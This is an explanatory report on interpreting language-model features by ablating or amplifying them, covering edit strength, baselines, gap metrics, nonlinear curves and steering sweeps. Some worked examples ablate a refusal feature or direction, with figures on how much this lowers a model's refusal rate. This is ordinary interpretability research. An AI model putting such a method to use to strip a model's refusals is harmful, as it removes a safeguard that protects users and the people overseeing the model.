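# Comparing ablation with stimulation of model features: intervention strength, baselines and the gap metric

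## Features, ablation and stimulation

In neural network research, a feature is a direction in a network's internal activity that researchers take to represent one concept or function, such as a plural subject or refusing a request. The study of features belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by its internal computations. Much of this work concerns language models, which predict how a text continues.

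A feature may activate whenever a concept appears in the text, even if the model does not use that feature. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers edit it while the model runs and record the effect on the output. They either remove the feature, which is called ablation, or turn it up, which this report calls stimulation. Papers also call the second edit amplification, enhancement or positive steering. Many studies do both to the same feature and compare the results, sometimes as a single number, the gap between the two conditions. The meaning of the gap depends on the strength of each edit, the runs used for comparison and how the gap is calculated.

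### The residual stream and its decomposition

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that every layer updates in turn. This running state is the residual stream. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes the work of one layer as a sum:

next state = current state + attention output + MLP output

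Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. The formula is simplified, since real models also rescale the state between steps. Every component reads from the same vector and adds its output to it, so a researcher can edit features by stopping at some layer, adding something to the vector or subtracting something from it, and running the remaining layers on the altered state.

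The individual numbers in the vector rarely mean anything on their own. According to the leading hypothesis, superposition, a model stores more features than its state has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to separate these features. Its encoder turns a state into a long list of activations, most of them zero, and its decoder turns the list back into a state. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparse lists. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, that the list is usually 16 to 128 times as long as the state.

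For a state x at one token, the SAE gives the decomposition

x = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ + e

Here b is a constant vector, aᵢ is the activation of feature i (how strongly the feature is present at this token), and dᵢ is its decoder direction, the vector the feature adds to the state per unit of activation. The error e is the part of the state that the SAE does not reproduce.

As a toy example with two dimensions and three features, let b = (0.5, 0.5), and let the decoder directions be d₁ = (0.6, 0.8), d₂ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (0, 1). Suppose the encoder returns activations of 3, 2 and 0. Feature 1 then contributes (1.8, 2.4), feature 2 contributes (2, 0), and feature 3 contributes nothing. Adding these to b gives (4.3, 2.9). If the model's actual state is (4.4, 2.7), the error is (0.1, −0.2).

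The activations depend on the SAE as well as on the model. Their scale is arbitrary unless a convention fixes it, because doubling a direction and halving its activation leaves the sum unchanged. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues fixed every decoder direction at length one, as the toy case does, so that an activation of 3 moves the state by a distance of 3. Other SAEs may use a different scale, and Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues therefore warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) that one unit of activation in two different SAEs may not be an equal edit. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also describe a bias they call shrinkage, in which the usual sparsity penalty pulls activations towards zero and makes them systematically too small. The decomposition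 is also not unique. Zhao treats the features of an SAE as a proposal that still needs testing.

One simpler way to find a feature is to average the model's states for each of two classes of input, such as questions about known and unknown people, and take the difference between the averages as the feature's direction. The projection of a state onto that direction then serves as the feature's activation.

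### Forms of edit

All the edits in question replace the natural activation aᵢ with some other value aᵢ′. They can share one formula:

x′ = x + (aᵢ′ − aᵢ)dᵢ

The constant, the other features' contributions and the error stay the same. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts the activation times the decoder direction from the residual stream. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) sets the activation to zero, decodes the altered list and adds back the original error. Both methods give the same result. In the toy case, ablating feature 1 to zero changes the state from (4.4, 2.7) to (2.6, 0.3). Leaving out the error gives (2.5, 0.5) instead. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the measured effect then mixes the removal of the feature with the damage from imperfect reconstruction.

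Ablation sets aᵢ′ to a replacement value. Zero is the simplest choice. Zhang and colleagues list two others, the feature's mean and its value in another context. Stimulation comes in three forms:

- Scaling multiplies the natural activation: aᵢ′ = k·aᵢ.
- Clamping fixes the activation at a set value, whatever it was before: aᵢ′ = c.
- Adding puts a set amount of the decoder direction into the state, which amounts to aᵢ′ = aᵢ + α.

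"We turned the feature up by ten" could describe any of these edits. The table uses an example feature whose highest activation on ordinary inputs is 12. It shows the activation that each edit imposes at three tokens, where the feature before the edit is inactive, at 3, and at its maximum.

| Edit | Natural activation 0 | Natural activation 3 | Natural activation 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
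| Multiply by ten | 0 | 30 | 120 |
| Set to ten | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Set to ten times the maximum | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Add ten units | 10 | 13 | 22 |

At the token where the feature has an activation of 3, "multiply by ten" gives 30, "set to ten" gives 10 and "set to ten times the maximum" gives 120. If decoder directions have length one, these edits move the state by 27, 7 and 117. Only "set to ten" stays within the feature's natural range, the activations it takes on ordinary inputs. Ten times the maximum, the setting used in Anthropic's best-known demonstration of feature steering, is far outside that range.

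In the column for 12, setting the feature to ten lowers it, so an edit that a paper reports as stimulation can partly suppress the feature at some tokens. In the column for 0, scaling leaves the feature at zero. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, notes this limit and contrasts scaling with adding, which can introduce a concept where the feature was inactive. Clamping can do this too. An average over many tokens hides this difference between the methods unless the paper reports how often the feature was active before the edit.

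Even "set to ten" is ambiguous. The formula adds the requested change along the decoder direction, but running the encoder on the edited state may not give ten. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, had this problem with a feature for unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B-IT, a small open model from Google. To get the activation they wanted, they had to make the push along the decoder direction about 3.5 times as large as the requested change. Researchers can therefore clamp a feature at the same number in two papers but push the model by different amounts, depending on whether they use the number to calculate the edit or as the target for the encoder's output afterwards.

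Edits also differ in where they act, from a single layer and token to many. When Che and Li zeroed a refusal direction at one layer and token, the refusal rate on 100 prompts fell by 5 percentage points. Removing the same direction at every layer and token lowered it by 45 points. A description of an edit's strength is therefore incomplete unless it gives the layers and tokens edited as well as the new activation.

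### Three meanings of "baseline"

Papers on feature edits use the word "baseline" for at least three things. One is the replacement value, the number that an ablation substitutes for the natural activation. Zhao uses the word this way when he writes of replacing a component "by a baseline value".

Researchers measure the effect of a feature edit against a reference run without that edit. The reference is usually the unedited model, but it can also be a run in which the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original state. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies an image classifier, reports its effects relative to such a reconstruction run, to separate the loss of one feature from the distortion that the SAE itself causes. This is a sound choice if the ablated run also leaves out the SAE's error term, but it would be a poor one if the edit keeps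 that term, because the two runs would then differ in more than the feature.

The word "baseline" can also mean a control edit, which is the same kind of edit made to a random or matched feature. It shows how much the output changes when a researcher disturbs the model in a comparable way without touching the feature of interest.

One experiment can contain all of these. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablating nine selected features to zero cut a model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating random sets of nine features, matched for how often and how strongly they are active, left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The replacement value is zero, the reference run scores 100%, and the control edit scores 93.6%. The drop is 81.6 points against the reference run and 75.2 points against the control edit. Both are legitimate results, but "a drop relative to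 baseline" could mean either. (Rajamanoharan and colleagues use "baseline" for something else again, the older type of SAE that theirs is meant to improve on.)

### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature is usually called necessary for a behaviour if ablating it removes the behaviour, and sufficient if stimulating it produces the behaviour. Zhao qualifies this, saying that ablation suggests necessity on the inputs tested and steering suggests sufficiency in the context tested. Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise limit both terms to the particular interventions and contexts studied.

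This reading should be tested, because other features may carry the same information as the ablated one, which is why *Many Are My Names* (2026) relies on steering. Strong stimulation may also trigger computations the model does not ordinarily perform.

Studies also define sufficiency differently. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which examines whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers, tests necessity by ablation, as usual. It tests sufficiency without stimulation, by checking whether the selected features alone largely recover the model's answer. Che and Li take the feature's natural value from an input that shows a behaviour, write it into a matched input that does not, and measure how much of the natural difference between the two inputs appears. They count ordinary steering as evidence of control only. A feature could pass one of these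 tests and fail the others. For example, if a feature's activation naturally reaches at most 12, and a behaviour appears at 120 but not at 12 or below, the feature is sufficient under stimulation but not at its natural values.

### Effects and gaps

To compare the two edits, a researcher first chooses an outcome Y. It may be accuracy, the share of prompts that the model refuses, or the difference between the model's scores for two possible next words. Four quantities follow:

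- The ablation effect is A = Y(reference) − Y(ablated).
- The stimulation effect is S = Y(stimulated) − Y(reference).
- The total gap is G = Y(stimulated) − Y(ablated).
- The asymmetry is D = S − A, the amount by which stimulation appears to matter more than ablation.

Suppose a model refuses 40% of a set of prompts when unedited, 30% when a refusal feature is ablated and 90% when the feature is turned up. Then A is 10 points, S is 50, G is 60 and D is 40. A and S are both positive when the feature promotes the outcome and both negative when it suppresses the outcome.

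The total gap equals A + S only if both arms share one reference run. Suppose the ablation arm uses a reconstruction run, in which the model refuses 36% of the prompts, while the stimulation arm uses the unedited model, which refuses 40%. A falls to 6 and S stays at 50, so their sum is 56, although the distance between the stimulated and ablated runs is still 60. The asymmetry rises from 40 to 44 even though the feature has not changed.

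Sign conventions cause a similar confusion. Zhang and colleagues define every effect as the edited run minus the clean run, which gives −10 for ablation and +50 for stimulation in the refusal example. With their convention, subtracting the ablation effect from the stimulation effect gives the total gap of 60, and adding the two gives the asymmetry of 40. Under the definitions above, adding gives the total gap and subtracting gives the asymmetry.

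The literature has no single definition of "gap", and several common uses of the word do not involve comparing ablation with stimulation. Zhao's clean–corrupted gap is the difference in outcome between an intact prompt and one altered so that the behaviour disappears, with no feature edited in either run. It is used as a reference for experiments that copy internal states from one run into the other. Che and Li's installation gap is the part of a natural difference between two inputs that remains after they write the feature's value from one input into the other, so a large gap counts against the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues' gap of 42.2 points is the difference between two steering methods' scores on a test of output language (84.5 and 42.3). Before comparing gaps from different papers, a reader has to check which two runs, inputs or methods each gap is measured between.

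## The arithmetic of the gap

Ablation and stimulation both replace a feature's natural activation with another value, so one curve can describe them both. Take a single input and a single token, and let y(a) be the outcome when the feature has activation a at that token. A plot of y against a is the feature's dose-response curve. Suppose the natural activation is a₀, ablation sets it to zero and stimulation multiplies it by k. The ablation effect, stimulation effect, total gap and asymmetry are then:

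- A = y(a₀) − y(0)
- S = y(ka₀) − y(a₀)
- G = y(ka₀) − y(0)
- D = y(ka₀) + y(0) − 2y(a₀)

All four depend on the same three points on the curve. The curve's shape determines what we can infer from them about the feature, and the simplest shape is a straight line.

### The linear case

If every unit of activation changes the outcome by the same amount b, then y(a) = y(0) + b·a, and the four quantities reduce to:

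- A = b·a₀
- S = (k − 1)·b·a₀
- G = k·b·a₀
- D = (k − 2)·b·a₀

Suppose the outcome is a logit, the raw score a language model computes for a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose also that the feature adds b = 0.1 logits per unit of activation, its natural activation is 3 and the scaling factor is 10. Ablation moves the activation from 3 to 0 and lowers the logit by 0.3. Stimulation moves it from 3 to 30 and raises the logit by 2.7. The total gap is 3.0 and the asymmetry is 2.4.

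Each unit of activation adds 0.1 logits everywhere on the line, so stimulation has nine times the effect of ablation only because it changes the activation by nine times as much. This ratio is k − 1, so it would be 4 at k = 5 and 99 at k = 100. A larger k also inflates the total gap, G. At k = 10, stimulation accounts for nine tenths of G for any feature with a linear response.

The asymmetry disappears at k = 2. Doubling moves the activation from 3 to 6, the same distance as ablation to zero but in the opposite direction, and each edit changes the logit by 0.3. If an ablation instead sets the activation to another value r, the matching stimulation sets it to 2a₀ − r. For example, if a researcher ablates the feature to a mean of 1, the matching stimulation sets it to 5.

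Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used the symmetric pair on BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. Their study predates the use of SAEs on language models, so they edited individual neurons. For each fact, such as the capital of Ireland, they identified an average of about four neurons, then set them to zero or doubled them. Zeroing lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling raised it by 31.17%. These averages are close in size, as they would be if the effect were linear, but they are weak evidence of linearity because they pool percentage changes over many facts, and curves that bend in opposite directions could cancel out. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) used the same two edits.

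### Dividing by the size of the edit

A researcher who wants to use a larger factor can divide each effect by the change in activation that caused it. In the example, ablation gives 0.3 / 3 = 0.1 logits per unit and stimulation gives 2.7 / 27 = 0.1, so the spurious factor of nine disappears. If the decoder direction does not have length one, the researcher should instead divide by the distance the edit moves the model's state.

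The size of an edit also depends on how many tokens it covers. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, steered features at the final token of each prompt but ablated them at every token after the first. Comparing two such interventions per unit of edit would require adding up the activation that ablation removed at all of those tokens.

Steering studies often report a slope for similar reasons. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) applies a steering vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fits a straight line to the average outcome and measures steerability by the line's slope. The slope uses more of the curve than a single stimulated run does, but it still describes only the range of strengths tested. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) warns that a fitted slope and an effect read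 at one strength agree only where the response is proportional and linear, and its own data did not meet that condition.

Dividing each effect by its edit size corrects for the difference in size between the two edits, but when the curve bends, the result still depends on where each edit falls on the curve. The ablation figure is the average slope between 0 and a₀, and the stimulation figure is the average slope between a₀ and ka₀. Suppose the example feature adds 0.1 logits per unit up to an activation of 10 and nothing beyond it. Ablation still gives 0.1 per unit. Tenfold scaling raises the logit by 0.7 over 27 units, or 0.026 per unit, and hundredfold scaling also raises it by 0.7, but over 297 units, or 0.002 per unit. Stimulation looks stronger than ablation before the division and weaker after it, and the further the scaling goes past an activation of 10, the weaker it looks. It is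 better to report the undivided effects and the edit sizes too, so that readers can see which part of the curve each figure covers.

### What the total gap leaves out

The reference outcome y(a₀) cancels out of G. In the refusal example, the refusal rate is 30% under ablation and 90% under stimulation, so the total gap is 60 points regardless of how often the unedited model refuses. If the unedited model refuses 40% of the time, then A is 10 and S is 50, and most of its refusals do not depend on the feature. If it refuses 85% of the time, then A is 55 and S is 5, and most of its refusals depend on the feature. Reporting only the 60-point gap does not distinguish these cases.

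The cancellation is useful when the reference run is noisy or the choice of reference is disputed, because G stays the same. The asymmetry D contains the reference outcome twice, so it shifts by twice any change in that outcome. If both arms use a reconstruction run with a refusal rate of 36% as their reference, instead of the unedited model's 40%, G remains at 60 but D rises from 40 to 48. A reader can recover the two effects from G and D together, as A = (G − D)/2 and S = (G + D)/2, but not from G alone.

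The loss of information is worst when the two edits push the outcome in the same direction. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.5 when the feature is at zero, 1.0 at its natural activation and 0.5 at ten times that. Then A = 0.5, S = −0.5 and G = 0. Both edits halve the accuracy, but the total gap is the same as for a feature that the model ignores. The asymmetry D is −1.0, which wrongly suggests that ablation matters more than stimulation. D compares the importance of the two edits only when A and S have the same sign.

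Such a curve is plausible wherever a behaviour needs a moderate activation or a strong push damages the model. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), for instance, some models lost accuracy at high steering strength. The comparison neurons in the BERT study, which Dai and colleagues chose only for their high activation, are a milder example. Zeroing these neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 1.47% and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%, so the total gap is 0.20% of the original probability. The gap hides little here because both effects are small, but in the case of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5 it hides two large effects.

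### Inputs on which the feature is silent

An SAE feature is inactive on most inputs. Clamping and adding still have an effect on those inputs, but scaling and ablation to zero do not. The average effect over a test set therefore depends on how often the feature is active and on the form of stimulation.

Suppose the example feature is active on 20% of inputs, always at 3, with a slope of 0.1 logits per unit everywhere. The table shows the size of the effect, in logits, for ablation and for three stimulations that each raise an active feature from 3 to 6.

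| Edit | Active inputs (20%) | Silent inputs (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate to zero | 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Double | 0.3 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Add three units | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Set to six | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

On inputs where the feature is active, all four edits are equally strong. Averaged over all inputs, adding appears five times as strong as ablation and clamping nine times as strong, but only because these two edits also switch the feature on where it was off. It is reasonable to test whether a feature can introduce a behaviour on inputs where it is silent, but ablation to zero changes nothing on those inputs. Ablation and stimulation are therefore comparable only where the feature is active, and a study should report those inputs separately. Ablation to the mean complicates the comparison further because it raises the feature on silent inputs.

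Clamping can lower a feature as well as raise it, so its effects may cancel out when the natural activation varies across inputs. In the linear case, the effect of clamping at c is b·(c − a₀). If b is 0.1 and the activations on two inputs are 2 and 10, clamping at 6 changes the logit by +0.4 and −0.4, which average to zero. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses addition for this reason. Even with addition, an average can hide opposite effects if the slope is positive on some inputs and negative on others, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also reports the fraction of inputs on which steering moves the outcome the wrong way.

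Matching the average size of the two edits can still leave a gap between their effects, even if the feature is always active and every curve is straight. Suppose the feature has an activation of 1 and a slope of 0.3 on one input, and an activation of 5 and a slope of 0.1 on another. Ablation lowers the outcome by 0.3 and 0.5, or 0.4 on average. Adding 3 units, the mean activation, raises it by 0.9 and 0.3, or 0.6 on average. Both edits have an average size of 3, but adding looks 1.5 times as strong.

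Guo and colleagues derive the reason. To a first approximation, the effect of an edit is its size multiplied by the slope, and the average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance:

average ablation effect = mean activation × mean slope + covariance of activation and slope

In the example this is 3 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4. The covariance is negative because the activation is high where the slope is low. Adding a fixed amount has no covariance term, since the size of the edit does not vary. Doubling has the same term as ablation, so the two remain symmetric. Guo and colleagues found that the covariance was larger in magnitude than the product of the means for a substantial share of the features they tested. This happens easily with rarely active features, because their activation varies a great deal relative to its mean.

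### Ceilings and floors

Many studies measure outcomes as probabilities or rates, which cannot go below 0 or above 1, so the largest possible effects of ablation and stimulation can differ. If a model refuses 40% of prompts without intervention, ablation can lower the rate by at most 40 points and stimulation can raise it by at most 60. If it refuses 95%, stimulation can raise the rate by at most 5 points.

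Distortion also occurs well before the outcome reaches a limit. When there are two possible answers, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is its logit minus the logit of the second. If d is 2.2, the probability is 0.90. Adding one logit raises it by 0.06, to 0.96, while subtracting one lowers it by 0.13, to 0.77. The two edits are equal in logits, but in probability the downward edit appears more than twice as strong. At a starting probability of 0.10, the upward edit appears more than twice as strong instead.

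The next table applies this to the linear example at different starting points. Ablation always lowers the logit difference by 0.3, and tenfold scaling always raises it by 2.7.

| Reference probability | Ablation effect | Stimulation effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.024 | 0.523 | 22 |
| 0.50 | 0.074 | 0.437 | 5.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.030 | 0.092 | 3.0 |

The ratio in logits is nine in every row. Two studies of the same feature could therefore report probability ratios of 3 and 22 only because the model already tended to give the answer on one study's prompts and not on the other's. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) similarly warns that the same increase of 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

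Accuracy loses even more information, because it depends only on whether the correct answer has the highest score. If the correct answer leads by 0.2 logits, ablating the example feature reverses the order and lowers accuracy on that input from 1 to 0, while stimulating the feature leaves accuracy at 1. If the correct answer trails by 0.2 logits, ablation leaves accuracy at 0 and stimulation raises it to 1. The feature contributes the same amount to the scores in both cases, but accuracy makes it look purely necessary on the first input and purely sufficient on the second.

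Logits avoid the ceiling that comes from converting scores to probabilities, but the outcome may still not change linearly with edit strength, because the layers after the edit can respond nonlinearly. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* compares curves by how far one is displaced from the other along the axis of steering strength, because a ratio of slopes loses its meaning near a ceiling. The same method applied to ablation and stimulation would compare how large each edit must be to produce a given change in the outcome. That size would be undefined for an intervention that cannot produce the change at any strength.

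### Two features in an OR or AND circuit

The shape of one feature's curve can also depend on the states of other features. Suppose features X and Y can each be on or off. In an OR circuit the behaviour appears if at least one of them is on, and in an AND circuit it appears only if both are.

Heimersheim and Nanda use these circuits to show that removal and restoration can lead to opposite conclusions. Their method, activation patching, copies activations between a clean run, whose prompt produces the behaviour, and a corrupted run, whose prompt does not. In removal, the researcher copies a component's corrupted value into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks. In restoration, the researcher copies the clean value into the corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns.

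Suppose both features are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. In the OR circuit, removing X from the clean run has no effect because Y is still on, while restoring X in the corrupted run brings the behaviour back. X therefore looks irrelevant when removed and sufficient when restored. In the AND circuit, removing X destroys the behaviour, while restoring it has no effect because Y is still off, so X appears necessary but ineffective by itself. The same is true of Y, since X and Y have equal roles in each circuit.

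Removal and restoration start from different runs, but studies that ablate and stimulate a feature usually start both edits from the same natural run. Their results therefore depend on which features are on in that run. The table gives A and S for feature X in all four cases. The outcome is 1 if the behaviour appears. Ablation turns X off, and stimulation turns it on.

| Features on in the reference run | OR: A | OR: S | AND: A | AND: S |
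|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No row has an effect in both arms, but an average over inputs can still give any asymmetry, depending on the mix of inputs. If half the inputs have both features on and half have neither, the OR circuit gives A = 0 and S = 0.5, and the AND circuit gives A = 0.5 and S = 0. If half have only X and half have only Y, the OR circuit gives A = 0.5 and S = 0, and the AND circuit gives A = 0 and S = 0.5. Changing the inputs flips the sign of D for both circuits, although the model is the same.

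Strong stimulation can also make an AND circuit look like an OR circuit. Suppose features X and Y each have an activation of 1 when on, and a network implements AND by adding the two activations and responding when the sum exceeds 1.5. With Y off, setting X to its natural value gives a sum of 1, so the behaviour doesn't appear. Setting X to 10 exceeds the threshold without Y. X then seems sufficient, but only at an activation it never reaches naturally. The contrast between OR and AND that Heimersheim and Nanda describe relies on patching in natural values, so it may not hold under large scaling factors.

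A component's position in the network also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Removing either the head's output or the neuron's output breaks the completion. In a corrupted run, restoring only the head's output doesn't recover the completion because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron's output does because its value from the clean run already reflects both words. A feature late in a circuit can therefore pass both the removal and restoration tests, while the earlier features it depends on pass only the removal test.

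Real models contain arrangements of this kind. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examined GPT-2 small on sentences where it must work out who receives something ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"). They classified a connection between components as AND if only removal detected it, OR if only restoration did, and ADDER if both did. They then removed either one or two connections into the same component. For AND connections, removing one disturbed the output about as much as removing two. For ADDER connections, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one, as in a linear sum. Removing a single OR connection changed little, but this is almost true by definition, because connections were classed as OR only if removal had failed to detect them.

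Chen and colleagues also found that almost all OR connections came from components with the same function, which fits the idea that they are backups. Their results concern attention heads and MLPs, so SAE features may not combine in the same proportions. *Many Are My Names* reports a less formal, preliminary check on SAE features, in which ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to influence. The paper attributes this partly to the model's ability to derive the same information again from other tokens, which is an OR circuit spread over several positions. Che and Li, who write natural values into matched inputs, found a direction in one model that did much better on their restoration test than on their removal test, and a direction in another model that did the reverse.

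A backup can produce a gap even if it recovers only part of the loss. If it recovers 70%, a share that Heimersheim and Nanda cite from one measurement, an ablation effect of 0.3 logits shrinks to 0.09. Doubling the feature could still add the full 0.3. The ratio of the two effects would then be more than three, even though the edits are the same size and the feature's direct contribution is linear.

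### Conclusions that do not require linearity

The linear formulas predict the effects of small edits well but those of very large edits poorly. Guo and colleagues compared actual effects with the prediction from the slope at the natural state, in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For very small pushes the two agreed almost exactly, with a median ratio between 1.000 and 1.001 depending on the model. For a push equal to the feature's highest observed activation, the prediction had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that size, the error was more than half the predicted effect for most features. For ablations that had any effect, the prediction had the right sign 91% to 97% of the time.

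By that standard, multiplying an activation of 3 by ten is a doubtful case. If the feature's maximum is 12, the increase of 27 is 2.25 times the maximum, which is between the size at which the prediction mostly held and the size at which it mostly failed. The tasks were also short and had a single known answer, such as naming a country's capital, so the limits might differ for longer behaviours such as refusal. Zhao explains that the formula can fail because attention patterns, nonlinear gates and normalisation may all change after an edit. He recommends using it to find candidate features, which researchers should then test by intervening.

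Whatever the shape of the curve, a nonzero ablation effect shows that the outcome on those inputs depends on the difference between the natural activation and the replacement value. A zero effect shows much less, because a silent feature, a threshold or a backup can produce it. If the curve is smooth, the ablation effect also equals the integral of its slope from 0 to a₀. Dai and colleagues found their neurons this way, raising each one from zero to its natural value in 20 steps and summing the slopes. A therefore summarises only the part of the curve below the natural activation, however much it bends, and S summarises only the part above.

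If the effects per unit of activation differ on the same input, the curve is not a straight line, but this difference does not show which edit is more important. At k = 2, the asymmetry D measures the bend because both edits change the activation by the same amount. Suppose the outcome is 0 at zero activation, 0.3 at an activation of 3 and 1.5 at 6. Then A = 0.3, S = 1.2 and D = 0.9, so the feature has more influence above its natural activation than below it. For other factors, S − (k − 1)·A measures the bend by subtracting the effect that a straight line through the ablation result would predict from the stimulation effect. In the first example of this section, it is 2.7 − 9 × 0.3 = 0, whereas D is 2.4. A value of zero does not prove that the curve is straight, since a bend one way can offset a bend the other way.

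The total gap is more informative if the outcome never falls as the activation rises. A and S must then both lie between 0 and G, and a gap of zero means that the outcome is constant from ablation to stimulation. Three points are not enough to establish that the outcome never falls. An outcome that rises from 0.3 to 0.4 to 0.9 at the three measured activations could still fall somewhere between the last two, and only runs at intermediate strengths would detect the fall.

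## Experiments that vary the strength of stimulation

A comparison of ablation with stimulation usually measures a feature's dose-response curve at three points. A sweep, which repeats the stimulation at several strengths, shows more of the curve. Most published sweeps come from work on steering, which aims to make a model write about a chosen concept rather than to explain what the feature normally does. They still show how much the effect of stimulation depends on its strength.

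### Anthropic's studies of 2024

Feature steering became widely known through *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it at ten times its maximum activation, the model kept mentioning the bridge or answered as if it were the bridge. Anthropic opened this version to the public for 24 hours in May 2024. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe a milder case from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. When Templeton and colleagues set a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum, the model's advice on getting to a nearby grocery store changed from walking to walking across the bridge.

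Each of these results shows that the feature can control the output at the one strength tested. It doesn't show at what strength the effect begins, or whether the feature has a similar effect at its natural activations.

Later in 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic varied the strength of 29 features in a study of social bias. They tested the steered model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Ronge and colleagues report that coefficients between −5 and 5 did not significantly lower the score, and that accuracy was highest at 0. The Anthropic team called this range a "sweet spot". In the same study, turning up a feature labelled as neutrality and impartiality lowered the model's score on a test of social bias.

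Ronge and colleagues object that the MMLU result measures only damage. A feature might leave the score intact because it has little effect on anything, and by this test a feature with no effect at all would have the widest sweet spot. A sweep has to measure the intended effect as well as the damage to find a useful range.

### A narrow useful range

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce the Golden Gate demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using an SAE feature for the Eiffel Tower. The feature is in layer 15 of 32, is active on about one token in 14,000, and has a highest recorded activation of 4.77. While the model answered 50 general instructions, Louapre added the feature's unit-length decoder direction at every token, scaled by a strength between 0 and 14. A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 for mention of the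 tower, relevance to the instruction, and fluency.

Below 5 units, the model behaved almost as it did without the edit. Between 5 and 10 units it began to mention the tower, while relevance and fluency fell. Most of the change occurred at around 7 to 9 units. Above 10, the model mentioned the tower less often because it produced gibberish, such as the letter E over and over.

To choose the best strength, Louapre took the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero whenever one of them is zero. An ordinary average would have favoured no steering, because the unedited model scores close to 0 for mentioning the tower and close to 2 for relevance and fluency. The harmonic mean was highest at 8.5 units, where the average grades were about 0.75 for mentioning the tower, 1.5 for relevance and 1.0 for fluency.

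A larger test at this strength, with 400 prompts and longer answers, gave 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78. The harmonic mean of these three averages is 1.0, but Louapre calculated it for each answer separately and got an average of only 0.44. Many answers must therefore have failed completely on at least one of the three measures. The unedited model scored 1.67 when instructed to mention the tower.

The right strength also depended on the prompt. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at 8 units and produced gibberish at 11. Stimulation had no obvious effect at 8 when the prompt asked for business ideas, but at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower. The average curve therefore combines prompts with different thresholds and may rise more gradually than the curve for any single prompt.

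This sweep shows how much the gap can change with stimulation strength. On general instructions, the feature is almost always inactive and the unedited model scores 0, the lowest possible grade, for mentioning the tower. The ablation effect A is therefore zero, whatever the feature does in texts about Paris. The total gap and the asymmetry both equal the stimulation effect, which is near zero at 4 units, about 0.75 at 8.5 and lower again above 10. Three researchers who each tested one of these strengths would disagree about whether the feature matters.

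### Why the curve is flat and then steep

An activation plateau is a range of strengths over which an edit changes almost nothing. The Eiffel Tower feature has one from 0 to about 5 units. Plateaus can come from how researchers measure the outcome or from the network itself.

The first possibility follows from the relation between logits and probabilities. Suppose the next word would be "Eiffel" with a probability of 0.0001, and each unit of stimulation adds 1 to that word's logit. The probability is still only 0.005 after 4 units, but it reaches 0.23 after 8 and 0.94 after 12. Readers of the generated text would see no effect, then a sudden change, then saturation, although the logit increases linearly. Generation makes the rise even steeper, because once the model has written "Eiffel", that word influences everything it writes next.

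The network could also counteract small edits. Louapre suggests, without testing the idea, that later layers may activate "suppressor" features when a concept is too strong, and gives the example of a model that claims to be the Eiffel Tower and then takes it back. A sweep that recorded logits could help distinguish the two explanations, since a plateau caused only by the conversion to probabilities would disappear, while one caused by later layers would remain.

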